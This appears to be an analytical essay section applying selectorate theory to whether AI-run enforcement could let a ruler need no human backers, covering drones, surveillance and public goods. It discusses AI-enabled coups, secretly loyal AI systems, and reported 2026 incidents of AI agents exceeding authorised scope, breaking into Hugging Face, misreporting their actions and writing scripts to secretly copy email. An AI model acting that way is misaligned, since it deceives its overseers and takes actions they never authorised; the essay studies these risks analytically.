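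An able lieutenant becomes more dangerous to the ruler with each crisis he solves. He puts his followers into key posts, learns the ruler's weaknesses and looks more like a possible successor. In the model, he and the ruler divide a fixed amount of new political power each period, and his share rises with the number of crises he has solved in a row. Each man also has a personal stock of power, and only he knows its exact size.

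The next table uses the authors' sample shares. The amounts are invented. There are 12 units of new power to divide, and each man has a personal stock of 1 to 4 units.

| Crises solved in a row | Lieutenant's share | Lieutenant's power | Ruler's power | Who would win a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 5–8 | 9–12 | the ruler |
| 3 | 1/2 | 7–10 | 7–10 | neither can be sure |
| 4 | 3/4 | 10–13 | 4–7 | the lieutenant |

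After two crises, the ruler may have his last chance to purge his lieutenant safely. A purge would leave him facing the next crisis with an untested replacement. But if he waits, that crisis may leave both men unsure who is stronger, and in the model this uncertainty can lead to civil war. A crisis that calls for the ruler's own skill resets the lieutenant's count of crises to zero, so a mixture of threats is safer for the ruler than a long war.

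A lieutenant strong enough to take over may still decide not to. Suppose half of all crises call for the ruler's skill, half of those are strong, and a replacement has a 40 per cent chance of being able enough. If the lieutenant overthrew a ruler of proven ability, the regime would have a 15 per cent chance of collapse in the next period (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6). If the ruler knows that this risk deters his lieutenant, he has no need to purge him. Two people who need each other can therefore stay together, although the small-group model predicts that one would expel the other.

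Shih and colleagues give Heinrich Himmler as an example. By 1944 he controlled Nazi Germany's secret police and a sizeable part of its armed forces, yet he did not try to replace Hitler. They suggest that Himmler lacked the charisma to mobilise the country for total war, while Hitler needed Himmler's SS and Gestapo. They also note that Mao purged Peng Dehuai, who commanded the Chinese forces in the Korean War, only after the war ended. Both cases fit the model, but Shih and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and Himmler may have just been loyal or afraid.

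The two theories disagree mainly about how much an incompetent aide would harm the ruler. A ruler can tolerate a loyal fool whose mistakes might lead to a bad harvest or a lost province, but if those mistakes could end the regime, the fool is as dangerous as a traitor. Shih and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who put incompetent loyalists in crucial positions and whose government collapsed within three weeks of the American-led invasion in 2003. Better generals probably wouldn't have saved him from an army that strong, but they might have helped him against a weaker enemy. Shih and colleagues' result also requires that the ruler can purge an aide who becomes too strong. A ruler who can't do so has more reason to choose an aide who is unlikely to threaten him.

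Pay matters much less in the lieutenant model than in selectorate theory. High pay is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability, because a lieutenant always does worse than a ruler and so can always gain from a coup. The loser's fate matters more. If officials can count on a comfortable retirement, a ruler has less to fear from being forced out and so less reason to purge an able lieutenant early. Shih and colleagues think that Deng Xiaoping's generous pensions, which even some purged officials received, may have helped to keep China stable. In a trio, the same guarantee could reduce stability, because a member who could retire on nearly as much as his present share would have little reason to fear being the next victim, and so might not refuse a plot.

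### Which model to use

The choice depends less on an exact headcount than on whether the loss of one particular person would change who could defeat whom.

1. List the ruler and everyone who could help to remove him, and note whom he could replace quickly.
2. If the backers are numerous, roughly equal and easy to replace, use the selectorate formulas. They need the revenue R, the coalition size W, the selectorate size S, the price of public goods p, the backers' patience δ and an assumption about how they value money.
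3. If there are only a few backers, or one is much stronger than the rest, use the small-group model. It needs each member's power, including the ruler's, and the share of power that an expulsion takes. Check also whether any two members trust each other and whether they could bring in a newcomer.
4. Repeat the small-group calculation with slightly different powers. If the answer changes, as it does between equal and nearly equal members, the evidence is too weak to predict who will stay.
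5. If the ruler depends on an aide's skill, use the lieutenant model. It needs the kinds of crisis he faces, the chance that each is strong enough to destroy the regime, the chance that a replacement would be able enough, and the power that the aide gains from each success.
6. To estimate what the remaining backers cost, return to the selectorate formulas and treat the result as a minimum, since people who know that the ruler can't do without them can ask for more.

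## Judging whether automated enforcement reduces the coalition to one

A ruler who depends on his army commander might try to replace the army. If machines could do the work of soldiers and police, he would have fewer people to pay and fear. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think he might eventually need no human supporters. That depends on which people the machines would replace and how many people would be needed to keep the machines working.

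### The argument in steps

1. A ruler needs people to use force for him, or at least to threaten it.
2. Those people can refuse his orders or turn against him.
3. Machines that obey one person could use the same force without refusing.
4. The ruler therefore no longer needs the support of the people they replace, and W, the size of his winning coalition, falls.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems loyal to one person could eventually replace them all, and a leader who had taken power with human help could then replace his closest allies too. The argument concerns AI that they describe as far beyond the systems of 2025, able to outperform the best human experts and control robots as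 capable as human soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument about the supporters who help a dictator run the state and prevent uprisings, but who can also abandon or overthrow him.

Writers on internet forums have reached the same conclusion by other arguments. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would balk at, and that automated secret police would be hard to bribe. It compares them to the police whom empires recruited from a different ethnic group so that they would be willing to treat the local people brutally. Another post, *the window for political revolution is closing soon*, argues that revolutions work because the crowd greatly outnumbers the enforcers, an advantage that shrinks if a ruler can manufacture more enforcers. Some forum writers also use the terms of selectorate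 theory to predict that governments will favour a smaller group and neglect everyone else as AI reduces the number of people a winning coalition needs.

History supports the claims that rulers need enforcers and that enforcers sometimes refuse to obey. Bouteflika and al-Bashir fell in 2019 because their own coalitions abandoned them. The claim that machines will obey one person is a forecast about technology. Even if it is right, the winning coalition (W) need not shrink, because the machines may replace people whose support the ruler didn't need, and may make other people essential.

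The argument also covers two changes of very different size. According to *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), governments extended the vote partly because they needed citizens to fight in large armies, and automated warfare would make that bargain obsolete. This is a reason to expect a coalition of millions to shrink, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a dictator with ten backers could manage with one, because he already rules without most of his citizens' support.

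### A test of who is essential

Selectorate theory counts a person as a backer only if the ruler needs him. In the Harvard talk that Growth Lab published, Bueno de Mesquita noted that a winning coalition can also consist of blocs. An analyst can turn this definition into a test by asking two questions about each person or bloc:

- If he withdrew and nobody took his place, would the ruler fall?
- Could the ruler replace him before that happened?

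Suppose a ruler's machines would break down six months after his last engineer left, and a new engineer needs two months of training. The ruler needs an engineer, but he can replace the current one before the machines fail. If training took a year, the machines would fail before a replacement was ready, so he would need the engineer he has.

A job adds to the winning coalition, W, if the ruler would fall if it were left empty. The selectorate for that job, S, is the number of people who could fill it in time. That number largely determines what the ruler has to pay a single backer.

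Testing people one at a time can mislead, because the ruler would survive any one soldier going home but not the whole army. The analyst should repeat the test for any group whose members are likely to act together. If soldiers follow their officers, the analyst should count the officers. If soldiers decide for themselves, W is the smallest number of soldiers the ruler needs to survive.

A person can withdraw support from a ruler by stopping work or by working for a challenger. In the selectorate model, a ruler falls only if his own coalition breaks and the challenger can assemble another. A mechanic who stops work weakens the ruler without helping the challenger, while someone who transfers control of the machines to the challenger does both. A person with that access may be essential even if he does no daily work, because the ruler depends on him not to use it.

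### Applying the test to each role

The next table applies the test to a force made up mostly of machines. The answers are judgements, since nobody has published such a test.

| Role | Would the ruler fall without them? | Could he replace them in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | yes, if many leave together and machines can't do their work | individuals, but not a whole force |
| Commanders | yes, if the machines or troops take orders from them | sometimes |
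| Operators | yes, if most of them leave together | probably, if training is short |
| Maintainers | yes, after weeks or months | depends on how specialised the work is |
| Chip and parts suppliers | yes, once stocks run out | depends on how many suppliers exist |
| The developer that trains and updates the systems | at once if it can disable them, otherwise slowly | with difficulty |
| Holders of access credentials | possibly at once | not if they alone can grant access |

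**Soldiers and operators.** The best current evidence on uncrewed forces comes from Ukraine. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, describes how three aerial drones and two ground vehicles attacked five Russian soldiers near Dobropillya. No Ukrainian troops took part on site, but human operators controlled all five machines remotely. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, describes Ukraine's ground robots as a first generation that works in teams with people and conventional equipment.

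Vehicles in an American test acted more independently. In mid-October 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent four ground vehicles to look for a simulated enemy at Fort Knox in Kentucky. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, one operator received a tip and sent out the group, and the vehicles then moved and detected targets on their own. The operator still had to approve any firing. A DARPA adviser said "they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". A person therefore still made the decision that a soldier might refuse to carry out.

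Madata's *Αυτόνομα ρομπότ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report, quotes Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that fully autonomous robots will spread irreversibly once the first ones reach the battlefield. His remark implies that none have reached it yet, although Kyiv already has AI-controlled turrets for shooting down drones. In his review, von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace military personnel entirely in the near term.

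None of these accounts gives the total number of people behind the machines, including planners, mechanics and drivers. At the Fort Knox ratio of one operator to four vehicles, a force of 10,000 vehicles would need 2,500 operators on duty, or 7,500 for three shifts. If each operator could supervise 1,000 vehicles, 30 would be enough for three shifts. Neither figure is W, since the ruler might be able to replace any of the operators within days. The evidence comes from battlefields and training ranges, but a ruler who wants to control his own population has to make arrests, guard prisoners and search homes. A machine that can hold a trench may not be able to do any of these.

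Automated surveillance still relies on people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six systems in six countries. In Xinjiang, officials enter reports on residents' religious practices into a policing platform that also collects data from cameras and phones. The Moscow metro's facial recognition system identified 141 people whom the authorities had detained over protests by 2022. British police operators have wide discretion over how they use facial recognition vans.

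The study also shows that automation can weaken refusal as a safeguard without removing the person who could refuse. The Israeli military says that analysts check the targets recommended by Lavender, an AI system it has used in Gaza. Investigative reports found that analysts spent only about 20 seconds checking that each target was male. An analyst who approves nearly everything could still refuse, but he adds little protection, and the military could easily replace him because the check is so brief. The study relies on public information about partly secret systems and gives no staff numbers, so it shows that people remain involved but not how many the authorities need.

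A commander is powerful because his troops follow him, but they may refuse if he orders them to attack the ruler. If machines replace those troops and take orders directly from the ruler, the commander loses his power. But if the machines take orders from the commander, he becomes more dangerous to the ruler, because they will not desert him. Automation therefore strengthens whoever gives the orders, who may not be the ruler.

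Whether a ruler needs his current maintainers and suppliers depends mostly on his stocks of spare parts. If his machines can run for 90 days without new parts and he can find another supplier in 30, he doesn't need the present one. If only one company can make a certain chip, he needs that company once his spare chips run out. The supplier may also live abroad. Madata reports that Alex Karp, the head of the American software firm Palantir, is a major investor in a new company planning to build an "army of robots". Selectorate theory draws the selectorate from a country's residents, so a ruler could need a foreign supplier who has no place in the theory's formulas.

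A developer is hard to replace if nobody else understands its system well enough to repair and update it. Its position is even stronger if it can switch the system off or change whose orders the system follows. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, governments developed two themselves and either bought the other four from private companies or built them with those companies. The people who operate a system can also end it. Amsterdam officials shut down SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud, after audits found bias.

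**Credential holders** have the passwords, keys or legal authority to give the machines orders, or to decide who else may. Their withdrawal can take effect at once, leaving the ruler no time to train a substitute. He may still be able to replace them if he can issue new credentials himself, so an analyst needs to know who controls the issuing of credentials as well as who holds them.

### Fewer people, or fewer essential people

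The number of people involved in enforcement and the number whose support the ruler needs can move in opposite directions. Flock Safety, an American company, sells licence plate cameras to police forces, businesses and neighbourhood associations in more than 6,000 cities. Sania and colleagues found that this fragmented network is hard to regulate or dismantle because no single body makes the decisions. Thousands of people take part, but probably none of them could stop it by leaving. A small automated force, by contrast, could have only a few staff but need every one of them.

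The next table compares several possible results of automation. It uses the repeated-game formula with the same values as the earlier examples, including revenue of 10,000. The group sizes are invented.

| Arrangement | W | S | Ruler's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation: five commanders with many possible replacements | 5 | 1,000 | 110 |
| Machines that depend on a hundred technicians | 100 | 300 | 625 |
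| Machines that need approval from two of three officials | 2 | 3 | 644 |
| Machines that one person other than the ruler controls | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Machines that the ruler controls and that need nobody else | 0 | none | outside the model |

**Technicians become essential.** Suppose a ruler replaces 20,000 soldiers with machines. The soldiers had followed five commanders, so those five were his coalition. He now employs 300 technicians and needs at least 100 of them to keep the machines running. Training replacements would take too long to help him in a crisis. His security forces have shrunk by more than 98 per cent, but W has risen from 5 to 100, and he has to spend nearly six times as much on his backers. About half of that spending would go on public goods, so the public might gain.

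The formula may exaggerate the technicians' strength, because it assumes that a challenger can approach them and promise them places in his government. Technicians scattered across many bases could find it harder to act together than five generals who meet every week. They also don't command armed men who could protect them during a strike. If they can't organise, the ruler may depend on their work without fearing that they will stop.

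A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* imagines a state built around tens or hundreds of powerful technology leaders, who must motivate thousands or tens of thousands of skilled AI engineers. This is only a guess, but it shows that someone can expect AI to concentrate military power without expecting one-man rule.

**A few credential holders can't be replaced.** Suppose the machines carry out an order to use force only if two of three named officials approve it, and nobody else can approve it. The ruler's coalition is now smaller than when he had five commanders, but he has to spend 644 instead of 110. As in a junta, the loyalty norm is weak. The officials could also bargain for more than the formula gives.

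The small-group model addresses whether the three would stay together, but it assumes that a member's power comes from things like troops, money or followers, which he may keep after a quarrel. An official whose power comes from a credential loses that power as soon as someone revokes the credential. If the ruler can revoke it and appoint a new official the same night, S may be in the thousands and the approval rule hardly restrains the ruler.

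As one of its main safeguards, Forethought recommends that governments design command structures so that no individual can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, for example by requiring several senior officials to approve orders. In selectorate terms, such a rule would set a minimum size for the winning coalition. It would work only if the ruler couldn't replace those officials with people who approved whatever he wanted. Judicial control over their appointment and dismissal might therefore protect the public more than adding a fourth or fifth official.

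**One person has sole control.** If that person is the ruler's chief engineer, the ruler has a coalition of one with no possible substitute, and the engineer could claim the whole revenue. He might also expel the ruler, since he controls all the machines and could probably do so. In the small-group model, the stronger member of any unequal pair expels the weaker.

A ruler with sole control of the machines rules alone only if they can also maintain, supply and update themselves, or if he can easily replace everyone who does this work. Otherwise those people still count towards W. He also has to know that his control is real, which a politician or general could hardly confirm by inspecting the software himself. Forethought warns that developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that the systems seem to serve an institution but actually serve somebody else. A ruler with such a system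 might believe that he needed nobody while depending on a developer whose power he didn't know about. He could use a second AI system to check the first, but he would have to trust whoever built the second.

Automation is therefore unlikely to reduce the coalition to exactly one. Machines or easily replaced people would have to fill every essential role but one, and the holder of that last role would have to refrain from taking over. With machines like those in Ukraine and at Fort Knox, power is more likely to move from people who command soldiers to people who operate, repair and control machines. Whether W rises or falls then depends on how many of these people the ruler can replace.

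### Whether the machines would obey

The third step of the argument assumes that the machines are obedient. An obedient machine carries out the ruler's orders, takes no orders from his rivals, does nothing he hasn't authorised and reports truthfully on what it has done, but a machine can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. Meeting the first two is enough to remove the possibility of refusal that comes with human enforcers. Most of the failures that companies and journalists reported in 2026 involved unauthorised actions and false reports.

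In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, relaying Reuters, adds that the model had improved in one respect, because it was less inclined to avoid work.

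Other incidents involved AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that a British safety evaluation had also found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

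On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injections, instructions that outsiders hide in material an AI system reads. If so, an attempt to stop outsiders from controlling the system made it less predictable for its owner. A ruler who tried to protect his machines from a challenger might face the same problem.

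These failures don't limit a ruler the way a soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd does. An armed machine that exceeded its instructions, as these agents did, might use more force than the ruler ordered. None of the reports describes an agent that refused an order on moral grounds or sided with a political rival.

The failures suggest that a ruler would need more people than the argument assumes. If a machine might act outside its orders and then report that all went well, somebody has to watch it, check its reports and correct its faults. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes Paul Cragg, a technology executive, saying that AI agents work towards completing a task and don't reliably understand limits that a human employee would take for granted. In a security force, the people who supplied those limits could become essential to the ruler.

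It is harder to estimate how often enforcement machines would fail in these ways, because the reports describe particular incidents and tests and don't give a failure rate that an analyst could apply to a police force. They also concern general-purpose systems working on open-ended computer tasks, whereas a vehicle that can only patrol a fixed route and needs permission to fire has much less opportunity to do something unexpected.

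But a vehicle of that kind also needs a person to give permission. To reduce W to one or none, a ruler would need machines that could plan, repair equipment and respond to unfamiliar situations without human help, and these would be more like the agents that overstepped. At present a ruler must choose between limited machines that need more people and capable ones that are less reliable. Better training might eventually remove this choice. A ruler who fears for his life might also accept faults that a company wouldn't allow in a product, so the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that rulers would wait for more reliable machines.

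OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is also evidence about developers. A customer who had planned to use the model in October couldn't do so, and a ruler who relied on an outside developer for new versions would be in the same position.

Automated enforcers could still refuse orders if developers built them to. Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be loyal to leaders by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law, especially in governments and armies. It worries that a head of state could overcome this pressure during a war or other crisis. A machine that refused illegal orders would restrain a ruler only until he could order somebody to retrain it. The developer's staff might then be able to restrain him by refusing to retrain it, as soldiers once could by refusing orders.

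### Foreign powers, saboteurs and suppliers

A ruler who needed no backers could still be overthrown by people outside his coalition, most clearly by foreign states. Von Knebel quotes an observation that Libyans were fairly well armed under Muammar Gaddafi, but that it still took NATO air power to help bring him down. Automated police would not make a ruler any safer from such an attack, and if he had bought them from abroad, the supplying country might know their weaknesses.

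Forethought's reply applies only to the leading state, which could gain such an advantage if AI progress is very fast that no other state could threaten it. Its ruler might then have nothing to fear from abroad, but all other rulers would face greater foreign threats, including from him. The reply also depends on how large the lead becomes and how long it lasts, which no one can measure beforehand.

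Saboteurs are another threat. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* predicts that mass protests will become easier to ignore, but that individual hackers and saboteurs will still be able to disrupt large systems. AI depends on large data centres and power supplies, which are difficult to hide. In the comments, one reader argues that a ruler whose robots can secure the country's mines doesn't need the population to see his government as legitimate. Another replies that no number of robots could secure the mines against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace the people living there.

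Their disagreement depends partly on how ruthless the ruler is and partly on how much human labour his economy still needs. A ruler who needs people to run the mines, factories and ports loses revenue when he kills them or drives them away, but he loses much less if machines do all of that work. Either way, a saboteur who damages a power station counts as a backer under the withdrawal test only if the ruler has to win his cooperation to survive.

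Opponents could also use the same technology. von Knebel cites a prediction that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available to non-government groups within two decades. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because their dependence on a strong security apparatus is a weakness as well as a strength and because AI can move elsewhere despite national borders. This objection is strongest for AI systems that the ruler doesn't control. It doesn't show that his own police machines would fail, but it suggests that he would need capable defences against other people's systems, and therefore a capable developer.

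Dependence on suppliers is the objection that bears most directly on W. A ruler can reduce it by storing spare parts, buying from several companies or producing at home, though home production may make him depend on new engineers and factory managers. Forethought expects that sufficiently advanced AI could design and manufacture military equipment without human workers. If that happened, suppliers and maintainers would no longer pass the test. None of the machines in the reports from Ukraine and Fort Knox is close to being able to do this.

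The number of people a ruler with automated enforcement needs depends on how long he must stay in power. To get through one night of unrest, he might need only an operator and whoever can authorise the use of force. To last several months, he would also need people to repair the machines. Over ten years, he would need chips, new equipment and software that could keep up with his enemies. An analyst who considers only the first night could find a coalition of one or two, while the same ruler might need dozens of people to stay in power for a decade.

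## What a ruler who needs no backers would provide

A ruler who needed nobody's support would have no backers to pay, so all of his revenue would be discretionary. Selectorate theory predicts a ruler's policies from what his backers will accept, so it makes no prediction about this ruler. What the public got would depend on his own wishes.

The repeated-game formula fails when W is zero, because a ruler who needs no backers doesn't have to spend anything. With the values used in the earlier examples, it still predicts that he spends 100 out of 10,000, all of it on private goods for a coalition with no members.

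Selectorate theory doesn't predict how much a ruler with no backers would spend on public goods. The earlier trend, in which public goods dwindle as the coalition shrinks, describes what a ruler has to spend, and a ruler alone may choose to spend more. If he put half of his revenue into public goods, the public would get 5,000, nearly twice the 2,721 that a ruler with 500 backers spends on them. He could also keep all the money, so the theory gives no reason to expect that a ruler who no longer has to bribe his cronies would look after everyone else.

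Losing the last backer may also change less than it seems to. A ruler with one easily replaced backer already controls 9,898 of his 10,000, so the theory predicts little about how he will use most of his money. The change is much larger if the backer was irreplaceable and took all the revenue.

Forecasting what a ruler with no backers would do requires knowing what he values and who will succeed him. Leopold II ruled both Belgium and the Congo, so his character cannot explain why he governed them so differently. But a ruler's character would matter far more if no coalition restrained him.

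A ruler who needs no backers may still have selfish reasons to provide public goods. He may fear a revolt, and he may want to tax what people produce.

### Buying off a revolt or making it harder to organise

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, add a revolutionary to the selectorate model. He promises a democracy in which the ruler would need half of the residents. People outside the ruling group decide whether to join him, and they revolt if

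chance of success × (value of the new government − value of the present one) > cost of taking part

Public goods affect this decision in two ways. People who already have good public services gain less from a new government. But "core" public goods, such as free assembly, help people organise, which makes a revolt more likely to succeed.

The article gives a numerical example with 10,000 residents, in which taking part in a revolt lowers each participant's payoff by 7. The next table applies the article's formulas to three levels of public goods. A successful revolt is worth about 50.4 to each participant, before subtracting what they would have received under the old government.

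| Public goods | Chance of success | Gain if the revolt succeeds | Expected gain | Do people revolt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 156 | 13% | 25.4 | 3.3 | no |
| 300 | 62% | 15.8 | 9.8 | yes |
| 500 | 98% | 5.7 | 5.6 | no |

The ruler is in danger between the lowest level, where people badly want a new government but can't organise, and the highest, where they could easily overthrow him but have little reason to. In the example, a ruler who thought only about his backers would face a credible revolt if he had between 39 and 662 of them.

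He can prevent it by cutting public goods to about 233 or raising them to about 465. Cutting is cheaper for him with 494 or fewer backers, and raising is cheaper with more.

His choice also depends on where his money comes from. Public goods make people more productive, so cutting them reduces the revenue of a ruler who lives on taxes. A ruler who lives on oil or foreign aid loses much less. Such income, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call "free resources", also makes a revolt more attractive when the coalition is small, because the public gets little of the money and would get more in a democracy. The ruler then has to further restrict people's ability to organise.

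In a talk transcribed in Carnegie Council's *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), Alastair Smith gave an extreme example from Burma. After Cyclone Nargis, survivors gathered in monasteries and schools. By Smith's account, the ruler, Than Shwe, feared they would organise against him and had the army drive them back into the flooded areas. He also took international aid and resold it abroad.

### What the tests found

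Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the model on countries where the threat of revolt was rising and on countries where it was falling. They counted the threat as rising if demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had together become more frequent over the previous five years. They then measured how "core" public goods changed over the next five. Their index of these goods combined civil liberties, radios per person, general strikes (as a sign of free assembly) and whether the government reported its tax revenue.

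Additional oil exports or aid worth 10 per cent of national income lowered the index by about a fifth of a standard deviation in countries with the lowest coalition score and a rising threat. The additional income had no clear effect in countries with the highest score.

The results support the claim about oil better than the claim about fear. Under the model, oil should make no difference to these freedoms when a revolt isn't a credible threat. Yet in countries with the lowest coalition score, oil's estimated effect was larger when the threat was falling (−0.014 on the index for each percentage point of national income from oil) than when it was rising (−0.010). Perhaps protests were falling because the ruler had already made them difficult, in which case he still had reason to fear them. The measures also overlap, since general strikes count both as a threat and as a public good.

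According to a footnote in the article, measures of health did not depend strongly on free resources. Rulers with oil therefore seem to withhold what helps people organise, but not necessarily clinics.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, examined whether such income keeps rulers in power. For a ruler with a small coalition, an extra 10 per cent of national income in non-tax revenue cut the risk of removal by about half. The same increase in oil exports cut it by about a fifth, but that estimate was no longer significant once the analysis included aid. They also cite the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle, who suggests that Benin and Zambia moved towards democracy after international lenders withdrew support in a crisis, while French money helped the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire survive without reform.

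The study also found that when protest grew by one standard deviation over three years, the risk of removal for rulers with small coalitions rose by 20 to 30 per cent in most of the estimates. Serious earthquakes increased protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Moving up one category in press freedom, which was rated "not free", "partially free" or "free", had a slightly larger effect.

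### What is left of the threat when machines enforce order

A ruler has little reason to fear a revolt that is almost certain to fail. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that revolutionaries have only a limited chance unless the coalition at least stays neutral, because it commands the state's armed force. They quote the military strategist Edward Luttwak, who wrote in 1968 that modern automatic weapons would cut down a mob of any size. He thought a general strike could overwhelm the government for a while, but that civilians would run out of food and fuel well before the army did.

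In *Mass Protests and the Military*, Croissant and colleagues survey forty crises between 1946 and 2014 in which nonviolent protests challenged a dictator. They similarly conclude that the military ultimately decides whether the regime survives. BTI Blog's *Militaries Hold the Key to Power in a Dictator’s Endgame* counts the military responses.

| Military response | Cases | What happened to the ruler |
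|---|---|---|
| Crackdown on the protesters | 19 | fell in 12 cases |
| Shift of loyalty away from the ruler | 15 | usually left office within a year |
| Coup | 6 | removed by the military |

In the 12 cases where a crackdown failed to save the ruler, he usually fell because of pressure from within his own coalition. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* examines 36 nonviolent revolts that succeeded after 1945 and finds that most succeeded only because the military allowed it. A sample of successes can't show how often revolts fail, but both studies suggest that protesters usually need help from people who serve the ruler.

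A ruler who needs no backers has no general who can change sides and no cabinet that can decide after a massacre that he has become a liability. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe suppressing opposition as a central duty of a dictator's loyalists, who do this unpleasant work only if he rewards them well. Machines that suppressed opposition for him would need no reward.

In the numerical example, automated force would lower a revolt's chance of success at every level of public goods. A reduction of about a third would be enough to make revolt not worth attempting at any level. The ruler would then have no need to buy people off, or to use censorship to stop them from organising. He might still censor them if he disliked criticism or didn't fully trust his machines.

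People could still stop working. Luttwak's argument that the army can outlast a general strike holds for only a few weeks. A ruler who depends on taxes also needs the strikers to return to work.

### Providing public goods for the sake of revenue

The economists Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson argued in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996) that even a selfish ruler gains from his subjects' prosperity. Olson had compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so people have no reason to produce more than they can hide. A stationary bandit robs the same people every year, so he does better by taking only part of what they produce, protecting them from other bandits and paying for things that help them produce more.

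In the same Carnegie Council talk, Smith put the advice more bluntly, saying dictators should tax people "just heavily enough that they don't stop working", unless foreign aid lets the dictators do without that work.

The example in the 2008 article can show how much a ruler alone would provide for this reason. He takes half of what people produce, and each unit of public goods costs him 200. If he provides g units, his revenue is

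1,000 + 5,000√g

where the 1,000 comes from free resources. One more unit brings in about 2,500/√g in tax, so he keeps adding units until this equals 200. That happens when √g is 12.5 and g is about 156. He then collects 63,500, spends 31,250 on public goods and keeps 32,250. If he provided nothing, he would have only the 1,000.

With one backer, the same ruler would provide about 168 units. Losing that backer would reduce public goods by only about 7 per cent, because the ruler provides nearly all of them to raise tax revenue. This is much more encouraging than the earlier calculations, in which revenue was fixed and public goods almost disappeared.

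The ruler would still provide only a quarter of the 625 units of public goods that would maximize total output minus their cost. He takes only half of any increase in output, so he stops when another unit would add 400 to output, even though it would cost only 200.

His interest in the public also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a road costs 100 and brings in 20 a year in extra tax. A ruler who expects to lose power in three years won't build it, while one who expects to rule for ten has a reason to. A ruler who couldn't be overthrown might therefore invest more than one who fears being overthrown, although he would still grow old and might not care what his successor collected.

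The ruler's revenue reason for providing public goods weakens as income depends less on people's work. If half of the taxed output in the example came from machines whose production didn't depend on public goods, people's work would bring in 2,500√g instead of 5,000√g. The ruler would then provide only 39 units, a quarter as many. If people's work brought in nothing, he would provide none for the sake of revenue. Automated factories would still need roads and power lines, which the public might also use, but the ruler would gain nothing from educating workers he didn't employ.

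A ruler who depends on people's work won't necessarily treat them decently either. Leopold II needed Congolese labour and took it by force. Force works better for simple tasks that an overseer can check than for work that requires skill and initiative, so a ruler with an advanced economy has more to lose by using it. But automated enforcement could make forced labour cheaper to supervise, which would weaken the link between production and public welfare.

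A ruler who needs no backers would at least have one less reason to keep his people poor. Smith said that a dictator does better by taxing heavily and choosing who gets the money than by letting people support themselves in a much larger economy, because supporters whose wealth comes through him are very loyal. A ruler who doesn't need that loyalty might prefer the larger economy.

### Surveillance as a substitute for public spending

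If fear of revolt makes rulers provide public goods, better enforcement should let them provide less. The most direct evidence comes from Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), a study of digital surveillance in China. Xu argues that dictators don't know which citizens oppose them, so they try to prevent an uprising by giving benefits to everyone. Surveillance lets dictators identify the determined opponents and arrest them instead.

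Suppose a county has 100,000 residents, 100 of whom would lead a revolt. Giving every resident benefits worth 10 would cost 1,000,000. If the government knows who the 100 are and can arrest each of them for 1,000, removing them would cost 100,000, a tenth as much.

Xu tested the argument by comparing Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. This method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a county after it gets a system with the change over the same period in counties without one. The comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between counties and of trends that affect them all. Surveillance increased arrests of political activists and local spending on public security, and it reduced the provision of public goods.

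The comparison would mislead if counties where unrest was already growing installed surveillance first, since they might have moved money from services to policing anyway. The study also covers local governments whose officials answer to superiors in the Communist Party. It doesn't measure how many backers China's leaders needed, and the police still made the arrests. It therefore supports the claim that better information can replace public spending, but it doesn't show what a ruler with no backers would do.

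*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) builds the same substitution into a theoretical model. In the model, better surveillance lets a government spend less on the public to reduce people's readiness to revolt by a given amount. The paper bases this link partly on Xu's study, so the model isn't independent evidence. The paper adds that surveillance produces data that can speed up AI research. If that research improved surveillance, public spending could keep falling. But the paper also considers how censorship and surveillance might hold research back.

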